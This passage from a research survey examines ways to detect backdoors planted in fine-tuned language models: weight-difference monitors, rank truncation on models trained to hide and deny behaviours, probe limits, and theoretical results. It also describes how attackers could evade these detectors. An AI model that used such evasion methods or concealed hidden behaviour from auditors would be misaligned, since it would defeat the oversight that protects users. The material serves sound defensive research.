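If the defender has the original model that the attacker fine-tuned, the weights look like a better source of directions than the activations. A pooled fit on activations finds the trigger's direction only when triggers are common, and a trusted fit does not find it at all. But planting a backdoor has to change the weights, and that change is present however rarely the trigger is used. *Watch the Weights* subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, applies singular value decomposition to the difference, and monitors how strongly each input's activations align with the leading singular vectors.

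### From a weight difference to an alarm

The method uses two matrices in each layer, the attention output projection $W^O$ and the MLP's down-projection, which turns the MLP's hidden values into its output. A layer writes to the residual stream only through these two. For the output projection, the decomposition is

$$\Delta W = W^O_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W^O_{\text{base}} = \sum_j \sigma_j\,u_jv_j^{\top}.$$

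If $z$ is the row of concatenated head outputs at one token, the change in the matrix alters the attention output by

$$z\,\Delta W = \sum_j \sigma_j\,(z\cdot u_j)\,v_j^{\top}.$$

Each $u_j$ is a pattern in the head outputs, and each $v_j$ is a direction in the residual stream. When the pattern $u_j$ occurs, the fine-tuned matrix adds something along $v_j$ that the original would not have added. The monitor then works as follows:

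1. For each of the two matrices, keep the 20 vectors $v_j$ with the largest singular values, which gives 40 directions per layer.
2. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. At every token, record the cosine similarity between the residual stream after the layer and each direction.
3. Store the lowest and highest similarity for each direction, with separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's.
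4. Raise an alarm if any token of a new conversation falls outside a range by more than 0.01, then widen the range to include it.

The monitor skips the last three layers for numerical stability.

The defender takes the directions from the weights and uses the ordinary conversations only to set the ranges, so they can find the trigger's direction without any trigger inputs.

A rare trigger can still rank high in the weights because training repeats it. One training step on one example changes a matrix by the product of two vectors, the layer's input and a correction to its output. If 100 poisoned examples share the same input pattern and correction, and each causes a change of size 1, their changes add up to a single component of size 100. If 900 clean examples cause changes of the same size in unrelated directions, their total is only about $\sqrt{900}=30$, spread over many components. Real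 clean examples also share patterns, such as the chat format, so their changes can also add up to large components. But the backdoor's rank in the weights depends on the trigger's share of the fine-tuning data, which the attacker must keep high enough for the backdoor to work.

The same decomposition also gives a score for head outputs, $z\cdot u_j$, which measures how strongly they contain a pattern that the fine-tuned matrix transforms differently from the original. The results below all use $v_j$ and the residual stream, so they do not test this score.

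### The threshold rule

Suppose the defender has recorded $n-1$ conversations and the next one comes from the same distribution. Each of the $n$ conversations is equally likely to have the highest similarity along a given direction, so the new one exceeds the old maximum with probability $1/n$ and falls below the old minimum with the same probability. With $t$ directions, the false positive rate is at most about $2t/n$.

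In a model with 32 layers, the monitor uses 1,160 directions and 2,320 ranges. The researchers set the ranges using nine tenths of 50,000 conversations from two public collections, WildChat and UltraChat. This gives a bound of about 10% on the false positive rate, but the measured rates were all between 0.2% and 0.7%. They are lower partly because of the tolerance of 0.01, and probably also because many directions respond to the same unusual conversations.

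If the most extreme recorded values set the ranges, a single trigger input among the recorded conversations can widen a range enough to hide all later trigger inputs. If 1 in 10,000 conversations contained the trigger, a sample of 45,000 would have about a 99% chance of including at least one. The defender should record conversations that the attacker could not have influenced, or set the ranges at high and low percentiles. Widening the range after each alarm causes a similar problem, because the monitor may then miss the second use of a trigger. The published detection rates are for the first use.

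### Detection rates

All the backdoors in the main test made a model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Some of the models were trained with LoRA, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning because it freezes the original weights and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. Others were trained with full fine-tuning or with poisoned reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences between answers.

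| Fine-tuning | Trigger | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end of the answer | False positive rate on chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Four types | 97–100% | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| LoRA | Several triggers in one model | 27% | 67% | 0.2% |
| Full | One string, or two that must occur together | 100% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Full | Several triggers in one model | 93% | 93% | 0.6% |
| Poisoned RLHF | One string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |

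If 1 input in 10,000 contained the trigger, a detector with a true positive rate near 100% and a false positive rate of 0.5% would raise about one real alarm in every 50. That share is still low, but it is several times higher than for the run-time detectors discussed earlier.

The researchers attribute the poor LoRA result to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in the recorded conversations. When they trained a new model with rare strings as triggers, the monitor flagged 53% of prompts before the answer and 70% by the end. Common trigger words therefore explain only part of the failure. However, the new model sometimes wrote incoherent text, which may also have affected the result.

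LoRA is a favourable case because it limits the rank of the change to the weights. If its thin matrices have rank 16, the 20 directions include the entire change. Full fine-tuning has no such limit, so its results are better evidence that the leading directions capture a backdoor. However, half of the full fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, and the rest were the same prompts without it. A large, useful fine-tuning run would make more changes unrelated to the backdoor, and these could take up some of the leading directions. The RLHF models are a more realistic test because their training also taught them to refuse harmful requests.

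Detection also depended on how well the backdoor had been trained. In an earlier round, the researchers used lower-quality data for full fine-tuning and got less coherent models. On these models, the monitor flagged 99% of trigger inputs for the single string by the end of the answer, but only 56% for the pair of strings and 73% for several triggers.

The monitor sometimes detected a trigger before the backdoor worked. Backdoors took about 250 training steps to mature, but the monitor flagged every prompt with the single-string trigger after 100 steps. The weights may therefore reveal that the trigger text appeared in training, regardless of the behaviour the model was taught. Comparison with a model trained on the same triggers but with normal answers, the control Petrowitsch and colleagues used, would show how much of the signal comes from the planted behaviour.

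### Weights and activations on the same models

One of the RLHF models allows a direct comparison with principal component analysis. The researchers recorded the residual stream in all layers, just before the answer, for 313 harmful and 313 harmless prompts. The first two components separated the harmful prompts with the trigger from the rest when the researchers added all 313 of them, but not when they added only ten, or 1.6% of the total. The variance condition for pooled fits predicts this result.

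A direction from the weights separated the same prompts cleanly, and it also separated triggers from harmful requests. It was the twelfth singular vector of the output-projection difference in layer 4, so a monitor that kept only the first few vectors would have missed it. The researchers could identify it because they had trigger inputs to test it on. In practice, the monitor checks all the directions at once.

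Having the original model is not enough to detect triggers reliably. A simpler detector runs both models on each prompt and measures the length of the difference between their activations. At a false positive rate of about 2%, it caught 96% and 97% of trigger inputs in two of the five RLHF models, but only 12%, 20% and 52% in the others. The weight directions caught at least 98.7% in all five. The simpler detector also flagged between 39% and 85% of harmful prompts without the trigger. Safety training and the backdoor both change the activations, and separate directions can distinguish the two effects, which are combined in the length of the difference.

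The monitor is less consistent at detecting topics. The researchers tested it on three models that other groups had trained to "forget" certain material, using questions about that material as the inputs to detect. By the end of the answer, the monitor had flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter in one model and 95% of harmful requests in another, but only 36% of questions about hazardous biology and computer security in the third.

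### What the defender gives up

The main drawback is needing a trusted copy of the exact base model to subtract. The researchers also tried decomposing the fine-tuned matrices directly, without subtraction. At a false positive rate of about 10%, this caught all the trigger inputs in two of the RLHF models, about 45% in two others and 7% in the last, which is no better than chance. Subtraction removes most of what the model learned in its original training, which can otherwise fill the leading directions. If an attacker planted the backdoor during the original training, there may be no clean model to subtract.

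The change must also be in the matrices the monitor reads. If an attacker fine-tunes only the query, key and value matrices, the differences in the output projection and the down-projection are exactly zero. The backdoors Zeng and colleagues studied were entirely in the last MLP, which this monitor skips.

An attacker could also reorder the coordinates of the model's internal vectors and change every matrix to match. The model would give the same answers, but subtracting the base weights would no longer produce a meaningful difference. The reordering is easy to notice because it makes the weight difference very large. A more careful attacker might spread the backdoor over many weak directions, so that none ranks among the top 20.

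### Why should a singular vector mean anything?

Singular vectors are perpendicular by construction, but the directions that training adds need not be. Suppose fine-tuning adds two behaviours of equal strength, whose directions in the residual stream are 60 degrees apart and whose input patterns are perpendicular. The leading singular vector then lies halfway between the two directions, and the second is perpendicular to it. Each behaviour's direction has an absolute cosine similarity of 0.87 with the first vector and 0.5 with the second, so neither vector represents one behaviour alone. A monitor that uses both vectors can still detect either behaviour.

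Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, asked when singular vectors do match something the model uses. They studied the matrix that determines where a head directs its attention, $\Omega = W^Q(W^K)^{\top}$. If $r$ and $s$ are the residual-stream rows for the query and key tokens, the attention score before scaling is

$$r\,\Omega\,s^{\top}=\sum_k\sigma_k\,(r\cdot u_k)(s\cdot v_k).$$

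A term is large only if the query token contains $u_k$ and the key token contains $v_k$. Franco and colleagues assume that each token's vector is a sum of features, meaning directions that stand for properties such as "this is a name". They proved that if a head learns to attend exactly when the query token has feature $x_1$ and the key token has feature $y_1$, the trained matrix has rank one and its singular vectors satisfy

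$$u_1\propto\Sigma_X^{-1}x_1,\qquad v_1\propto\Sigma_Y^{-1}y_1.$$

Here $\Sigma_X$ is the sum of $x_ix_i^{\top}$ over the features that can occur in the query token, and $\Sigma_Y$ is the corresponding sum for the key token. If the features spread evenly over all directions, both matrices are multiples of the identity and the singular vectors match the features exactly. Otherwise the singular vectors tilt away from directions that many other features share, much as logistic regression gives less weight to noisy coordinates.

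In a small artificial model that learned its features and its attention head together, the match held for 20 pairs of features at once. The features moved apart during training until they were nearly perpendicular, which reduced interference between them. When the researchers fixed the features and made them about as uneven as those in GPT-2, their average cosine similarity with the singular vectors stayed above 0.75.

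Nobody knows the true features in real models, so Franco and colleagues tested the theory's prediction that only a few terms of the sum should be large when a head attends to a token because of a few features. They used sentences such as "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to", which the model should continue with "Jerry". In the heads of Pythia-160M known to matter for this task, one to four singular vectors usually accounted for the attention. Randomly rotating the singular vectors removed the effect, so it did not come from a few large singular values. The largest terms often belonged to some of the smallest singular values.

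This supports using singular vectors but not keeping only the leading ones. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, found the same problem inside a single head of GPT-2 Small. Head 6 in layer 9 helps with the Jerry-and-Mary task, and several of its singular directions seem to do different jobs:

- The first direction responds 20 to 25 times more strongly to the first token of the text than to any other.
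- The seventh separates names from action words, with an average value of +3.5 for names and −4.4 for words such as "went" and "gave".
- The 28th picks out names, often more strongly at their first mention.

A detector that kept only the first direction would mostly learn where the text begins.

Ahmad and colleagues looked for the useful directions by training a mask to switch off as many directions as possible while keeping the model's predictions close to the original. On the Jerry-and-Mary task, the model made its original prediction 77% of the time with the remaining 9% of directions. On a task about comparing numbers, it did so only 33% of the time with the remaining 5%, so the other directions still mattered. The selected directions did better than the leading ones. They note that their descriptions of individual directions lack a formal justification, and that the masks do not fully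 establish what each direction causes.

Both studies decompose the complete weights of a head, and neither involves a backdoor. A weight difference might be easier to interpret because it contains only what fine-tuning changed. Some evidence suggests that its singular vectors affect behaviour. In *Watch the Weights*, removing selected directions from the activations of the model that had "forgotten" hazardous biology restored 77% of its original score on that subject. The figure for computer security was 39%.

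### Keeping one direction of the change

Auditors can use the same decomposition to look for hidden behaviour without monitoring any inputs. In rank truncation, they replace each weight difference with its leading component, $\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top}$, and add this to the base model. They hope this preserves the hidden behaviour while removing the effects of any later training to conceal it.

Researchers tested this on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, which the models were also trained to deny. They asked each truncated model about its unusual habits, then had another language model make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 85% to 98% of cases for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but in only 18% to 38% of cases, close to the baseline, for models that had learned it from example conversations.

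The decomposition may not be the only reason for this gap. Before they were trained to deny their behaviour, models taught from documents admitted it 59% of the time, compared with 10.5% for models taught from conversations. A model that cannot describe its own behaviour will not do so after truncation either. Training on conversations also tended to spread the weight change over more directions than training on documents. In one model taught from documents, most of the weight differences had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so a single direction dominated each of them.

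The weaker case is closer to an ordinary backdoor, which an attacker usually plants with examples that pair the trigger with the desired answer. Rank truncation also did worse on behaviours that appear only in certain contexts, which by definition include backdoors. It also revealed little in a small test on a model trained to exploit 52 known biases, where using one direction revealed none of the biases and using two or three revealed three.

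### Scanning weights without inputs

Some methods use the weights alone to judge a whole model. They could screen downloaded models, but a service could not use them to identify which prompt contains the trigger.

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) computed five statistics, such as the leading singular value's share of the total, for each of the query, key, value and output matrices of LoRA add-ons. A logistic regression on these 20 numbers correctly classified all 100 test add-ons for each of three model families. But it first needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned add-ons for each family, and the attackers did not try to evade it.

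*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tries to name the trigger without using poisoned examples. It scores every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight change acts on it. Uncorrected rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tuned models had a correlation of 0.78, so much of what looks like a fine-tuning change reflects the base model. Khilar therefore compares each score with those from several clean fine-tuned models. With this correction, the top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. A monitor based on weight directions might benefit from the same comparison, since some of its leading directions may also appear in every clean fine-tuning run.

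Restoring all the scanned weights to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%, so the scan had found a trace of the trigger in weights that the backdoor did not need. Attackers who added the scan's score to the training objective as a penalty could hide the trigger from the scan without reducing attack success. Larger models may also be harder to scan. Khilar cites a weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with 7 billion.

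## What can linear separation not tell us about behaviour?

Khilar's scan found a trace of the trigger in weights that the backdoor did not need. Activations can contain such traces too, so a straight line that separates trigger inputs from clean ones may depend on a trace that has no effect on the model's answer.

A defender who only wants to block prompts containing the trigger does not need to know how the model will respond to them. But using the detector's score to predict the model's behaviour assumes that the score reflects the model's decision and not just the trigger's text, that later layers use the direction the detector measures, and that a prompt classified as clean will get a normal answer.

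### Recognising a trigger and acting on it

In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to misclassify texts that mention "James Bond". They inserted the name into 150 training examples, such as positive film reviews, and changed the labels. A second version also learned two similar triggers, such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land". The table shows how often each version gave the attacker's label on new tasks.

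| Words inserted | Trained on "James Bond" only | Trained on similar names too |
|---|---|---|
| "James Bond" | 86.8% | 88.2% |
| "James" | 42.7% | 70.9% |
| "Bond" | 40.8% | 51.8% |

The models also made this mistake on about 20% of texts without a trigger, so in the first version, "James" alone had about a third of the effect of the full name.

A detector fitted to "James Bond" prompts and clean prompts could reach an AUROC of 1 by responding only to "James", if no clean prompt contained that name. It would give the same high score to a review that mentions another James. The first version usually classifies such a review correctly, whereas in the second version "James" usually produces the planted answer. The detector cannot tell these cases apart, because they differ in how the model learned to respond to the word. Testing the detector on partial triggers, one of the controls recommended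 for probes, would reveal the problem.

A trigger's position can matter as much as its wording. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) trained FLAN-T5-small, an older model with 80 million parameters, to call a film review positive if it ended with "tell me seriously". The phrase worked on 99.2% of negative reviews when it came at the end, 67.9% at the start, and 35.2% at a random place. "Seriously" alone at the end worked on 20.9%.

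Kulumba and colleagues found a similar gap in Gaperon-8B, a French-English model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during its original training. Three Latin words (nine tokens) cause the model to continue an English text in French. The model favoured French words on 98% of prompts with the trigger, but on only 12% when the nine tokens were randomly reordered. When whole words were reordered instead, the trigger still worked at least 96% of the time in every order except the reverse, where it worked 70% of the time.

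Comparing scores among trigger inputs only can test whether a detector predicts the model's decision. The "SUDO" trigger in Llama-2 worked on 76% of trigger inputs, so a detector that tracks the decision should score those inputs above the other 24%. A detector that only recognises the trigger word would have an AUROC of 0.5 in this comparison. But on a test set with equal numbers of trigger and clean inputs, it would predict the planted behaviour with an AUROC of 0.90, because nearly all the clean inputs are easy to tell apart from trigger inputs.

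### Does the model use the direction?

A direction can carry information about the trigger without influencing the model's output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses about which information a model uses. Testing such a hypothesis requires changing the activations and measuring the effect on the output.

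Ablation removes the information. If $w$ is a unit vector along the probe's direction and $\mu$ is the clean mean, the simplest version replaces an activation $h$ with

$$\tilde h = h-\big((h-\mu)\cdot w\big)w.$$

The component along $w$ is now the same for every input, and everything at right angles to $w$ is unchanged. If the planted behaviour disappears on trigger inputs, it depended on something along $w$. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) applied this idea to grammatical information and found that a high probe score did not mean that the model used the information for its predictions.

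Activation patching copies information from one run of the model to another. Kulumba and colleagues used three runs:

1. Run the model on a prompt with the trigger and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted version of the prompt, in which noise or other words replace the trigger.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but insert one saved activation from the first run.

They measured how strongly the model favoured French over English for the next token. If $L$ is this preference, the share of the trigger's effect that the saved activation restores is

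$$\text{recovery}=\frac{L_{\text{patched}}-L_{\text{corrupt}}}{L_{\text{trigger}}-L_{\text{corrupt}}}.$$

To test a single direction, researchers copy only the component along $w$. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), ablation shows what happens without the information, while patching shows whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour.

Suppose the trigger adds 6 to both coordinates of a head's output, each with a clean variance of 1, but later layers use only the second coordinate. A probe on the first coordinate would separate triggered from clean inputs almost perfectly, yet ablating or patching that coordinate would not affect the answer. The difference of means points along the diagonal, so ablating it removes the shift from both coordinates and stops the backdoor. But half of the detector's signal along this direction comes from the first coordinate,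 which later layers do not use. A successful ablation therefore does not show that the model uses everything the detector measures.

Ablating a direction may also fail to stop the backdoor even when the model uses that direction, because another head may carry a copy of the information. Ablation can also stop the backdoor just by damaging the model. When Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger with random noise, six of ten sample outputs were broken text. When they repeated the main tests with common English words instead of noise, most results hardly changed, but the recovery from patching layer 3 rose from 1% to 47%. Tests of a direction should therefore compare it with random directions and check that the model still works on clean prompts.

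Studies outside the backdoor setting show that a direction can separate inputs well but have little effect on behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The features closest to the probe's direction overlapped by only about 12% with the features that affected the model's answers. Removing features that belonged to both groups changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that were only close to the probe's direction and 1% for random features. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a linear direction perfectly separated real and invented names from layer 5 onwards. Pushing the activations along it hardly changed the models' behaviour and, if anything, led to more fabrication.

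### Features that detect a trigger but do not control it

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, ran these tests on a backdoor, using head outputs. They studied Gaperon's French trigger and a second trigger that makes the model write German. At several layers, they trained sparse autoencoders on the concatenated head outputs, the MLP output and the residual stream.

They looked for features that were active at the trigger's last token but not in translation requests or ordinary text. They then added single features to clean prompts to test whether the model would switch language, and removed up to ten features from trigger inputs to test whether it would stop switching. The table gives the best results for layer 15 of the 8B model. The values in a row can come from different autoencoders.

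| Activations | Trigger | Best F1 | Clean prompts that switch after adding a feature | Fall in switching after removing features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head outputs | French | 100% | 2% | 2 points |
| MLP output | French | 100% | 2% | 2 points |
| Residual stream | French | 100% | 89% | 79 points |
| Head outputs | German | 100% | 0% | 1 point |
| MLP output | German | 100% | 0% | 4 points |
| Residual stream | German | 100% | 0% | 92 points |

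An F1 that rounds to 100% is a remarkable detection result, because the ordinary text contained about 100 million tokens and such a score allows only a handful of false alarms. But the researchers used trigger inputs to select the features, and triggers made up about 1% of the autoencoders' training data. The comparison texts also included no scrambled or partial triggers, so the features may recognise only part of the phrase. When the autoencoders were trained without triggers, the best feature for the French trigger came from the head outputs and had an F1 of 82%.

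The features in the head outputs detected the trigger perfectly but had almost no influence on the language of the answer. The backdoor may still depend on attention heads, since Kulumba and colleagues found that heads in layers 3 to 7 carry the French trigger's effect to the last position. By layer 15, that information is already in the residual stream, so removing what the heads add at that layer leaves most of it in place. Removing a feature from the residual stream, by contrast, affects everything the earlier layers have written along that direction. The experiment shows that a perfect detector can rely on activations that contribute little to the backdoor's effect, but it does not test the heads that matter most.

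The German results show why both tests are needed. Removing features from the residual stream reduced German output from 92% to zero, but adding a feature never produced German. Those features were necessary for the switch but not sufficient on their own. The model had seen little German in training, which may be why German was hard to induce.

Antoun and colleagues also tried a cheaper way to find important features. If $h_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ and $M$ is the model's preference for French over English at the next token, the attribution score is

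$$A_j=h_j\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial h_j}.$$

Features can be ranked by an estimate of how much of the model's preference for French would disappear without them, assuming that the effect is linear. In layer 31, the last layer, three candidate features ranked among the 20 highest on 92%, 92% and 68% of prompts. Yet removing all three did not reduce the language switching. The model wrote French on 77% of trigger inputs, compared with 71% before. Adding any one of them to clean prompts produced French at most 3% of the time.

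The researchers interpret these features as signs that the output language is already set to French. Each feature may contribute a little to the next French word, even though the rest of the activation could produce that word without it. The ranking was also not very selective, marking 79% of the candidate features across all layers of the 8B model as important. A defender who wants to remove a backdoor therefore needs to intervene on the features, not just rank them.

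### When no line separates the inputs

Activations can contain signs of a backdoor even when a linear probe fails to detect them. Suppose the planted behaviour appears when exactly one of two cues is present (exclusive or). Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ equal 1 when the corresponding cue is present and 0 otherwise.

| $c_1$ | $c_2$ | Planted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | Yes |
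| 1 | 1 | No |

A line can detect either cue alone, since $c_1>1/2$ identifies the first and $c_2>1/2$ the second. To detect the behaviour, a linear detector would need weights and a threshold that satisfy

$$w_1>t,\qquad w_2>t,\qquad 0\le t,\qquad w_1+w_2\le t.$$

The first two conditions give $w_1+w_2>2t$. Since $t$ is not negative, $2t$ is at least $t$, so $w_1+w_2>t$, which contradicts the last condition. Cover's count leaves out these corners of the square.

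If the four combinations are equally common, the best line classifies three of them correctly, for an accuracy of 75%. The AUROC is 0.5 for every direction. For example, giving the first cue a positive weight helps separate $(1,0)$ from $(0,0)$, but it also puts $(1,1)$ above $(0,1)$ by the same amount.

A squared score can still separate the inputs perfectly where every linear probe fails, even if the detector is built without labels. Suppose a defender fits a decomposition only to clean inputs, with $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ in equal numbers, and keeps one singular direction. That direction is the diagonal through both points, so their reconstruction error is zero. The trigger inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ lie off the diagonal and have a squared reconstruction error of 1/2.

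The problem also nearly disappears when the cues are rare. If each appears independently in 1% of prompts, about 2% of prompts contain exactly one, but only 1 in 10,000 contains both. Flagging every prompt with either cue would catch every trigger input, and only about 1 in 200 flagged prompts would be a false positive. The rule is difficult for a linear detector mainly when both cues are common, such as a recent date and a request for code.

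A model that follows this rule must combine the cues somewhere. If an MLP computes the product $c_1c_2$, later layers can represent

$$c_1+c_2-2c_1c_2,$$

which equals 1 for trigger inputs and 0 for clean ones. A linear probe would then work on the residual stream after that MLP but could fail on the head outputs before it.

The combination can also become linearly readable by accident. Suppose two heads attend to the cues with different strengths. In the first, each cue gets as much attention as the rest of the prompt put together. In the second, each gets nine times as much. The attention weights must sum to one, so the total weight on the cues is:

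| Cues present | First head | Second head | Second minus first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.28 |

If each head output has a coordinate that records this weight, a threshold of 0.34 on the difference between the heads detects inputs with exactly one cue. Neither head can do this alone, which is a reason to concatenate their outputs. But the model may not use this difference, so a probe could find a perfect exclusive-or signal in a model with no such backdoor.

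There is some evidence that language models contain signals of this kind. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a LessWrong discussion, describes experiments in which linear probes on Llama-2-13B detected exclusive-or combinations of unrelated properties, such as whether a statement began with "Alice" and whether it contained "not". One participant suggested that competition for attention could be the cause. Another tried a similar test on a different model and got over 90% accuracy for each property but at most 75% for the combination, which a probe could match by detecting only whether either property is present. It is therefore unclear how common these accidental signals are.

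### A French answer that looks English inside

Kulumba and colleagues found a case where reasonable-looking probes misrepresented a model's behaviour. They trained a linear probe at each layer of Gaperon-8B to distinguish English from French, using 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. The probes classified ordinary French text as French at every layer. The researchers then applied the probes to English prompts that ended with the French trigger.

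From about layer 17 to layer 26 of 32, the probes classified these prompts as English with high confidence. The estimated probability of French rose to nearly 1 only at the last layer. A monitor that checked the middle layers for French would have wrongly predicted an English answer.

The information that causes the switch was present at all three layers tested: 5, 15 and 31. At each layer, the researchers replaced the residual stream at the last position with the version from a prompt whose trigger they had overwritten with common words. Each replacement alone removed about 95% of the trigger's effect. The final MLP accounted for about 63% of the shift towards French words.

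Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the trigger's signal travels at right angles to the direction that normally distinguishes French from English. They have weaker evidence for this than for the trigger's effect. Between layers 16 and 29, different sentence pairs gave inconsistent French directions, so there was no stable direction to compare the signal with. The probe's direction is also poorly determined, because thirty pairs provide only 60 vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

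The probes failed partly because they were trained to detect French rather than the trigger. Antoun and colleagues found a feature at layer 26 that identified prompts containing the French trigger with an F1 of 96%. The activations therefore did distinguish trigger inputs from other text, but not in the same way that they distinguished ordinary French from English. Probes that target the feared behaviour are particularly prone to this problem, because a defender who does not know the trigger may have only normal examples of that behaviour to train them on.

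Results for individual heads may differ from those for the residual stream. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* compared the mean outputs for triggers and for ordinary text in the target language, using heads that respond to both. The cosine similarity ranged from 0.13 to 0.80, depending on the model and the language, so in some heads the trigger produces an output similar to that produced by ordinary French or German text.

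### Limits in principle

Could a good enough detector catch every trigger? Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game between an attacker and a defender. The models are functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from a known class.
2. Chance selects a trigger $x^*$ from the distribution.
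3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on the trigger, but may differ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must say which.

The defender needs the trigger to be random. If the attacker could choose the trigger as well as both functions, the original and backdoored functions could swap roles, and the defender could not tell which was which.

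With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend on the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs to which its functions can give every possible combination of answers. For linear probes on a head with 128 coordinates it is 129, as the earlier counting argument implies. Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest probability of winning that a defender can guarantee is

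$$\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. Reliable detection is therefore possible exactly when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/\mathrm{VC}$.

The winning strategy uses the suspect function's outputs, not its activations. The defender runs the function on a random sample of inputs, small enough that it probably includes none whose outputs the backdoor changed. From these labelled inputs, the defender predicts what a normal function would answer on the suspect input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises an alarm if most predictions differ from the suspect function's answer. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes the output on one input in a million, the argument in the proof gives an error rate of at most about 1.5%.

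Rare triggers help the defender here because the sample is less likely to include them, whereas they hurt the defender in a pooled fit. But the theorem is of little practical use for language models. A network with billions of weights probably has a VC dimension in the billions, so the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one input in a billion. The general strategy also takes exponential time, and real attackers choose their triggers instead of receiving them at random.

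Christiano and colleagues therefore also ask what a defender can do efficiently, meaning in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They prove that if an algorithm can efficiently learn a class of functions from examples, a defender can efficiently detect backdoors in those functions. The reverse is not always true, so detection can be easier than learning.

Their example of fast detection, which uses decision trees, is closer to reading activations. A decision tree computes its output by following a path of yes-or-no tests. If a backdoor changes the output on very few inputs, the trigger must follow an unusually long path in either the original tree or the backdoored one, and random inputs rarely follow long paths in the original. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to run the tree once on the suspect input and check the length of its path.

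This approach does not extend easily to other kinds of function. Christiano and colleagues give an example of a logical formula that contains a backdoor even though every combination of inputs is common at every gate. Looking for a gate that receives an unusual combination would therefore not reveal the backdoor. A detector that examines each attention head separately could fail for a similar reason, if the trigger produces an unusual combination of individually normal head outputs.

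Under standard cryptographic assumptions, richer classes of functions provably allow backdoors that no efficient method can detect, even given a full description of the model and the trigger input. Attackers can also train models to make activation-based detectors less effective.

These worst cases may not be representative of backdoors from ordinary fine-tuning. Christiano and colleagues think normal training is unlikely to produce the kind of function their impossibility proof requires, though they consider it plausible that a trained network could hide its workings in a less formal sense. Fine-tuned backdoors can be compact. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) searched for the smallest set of components responsible for a backdoor in a chat model with about 8 billion parameters. Removing 0.42% of the model's components lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 0.4%, while the model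 kept over 99% of its general performance. The search used examples of the trigger, so the result doesn't show that a defender could have found the backdoor without knowing the trigger.

How much the worst case matters also depends on the attacker's access. An attacker who can only add examples to a training set has little control over how the model represents the backdoor, while one who supplies the finished model can choose its weights directly, as the impossibility result assumes. Obtaining the training data and earlier versions of the model may help in that case, because the result applies to a defender who has only the finished model.
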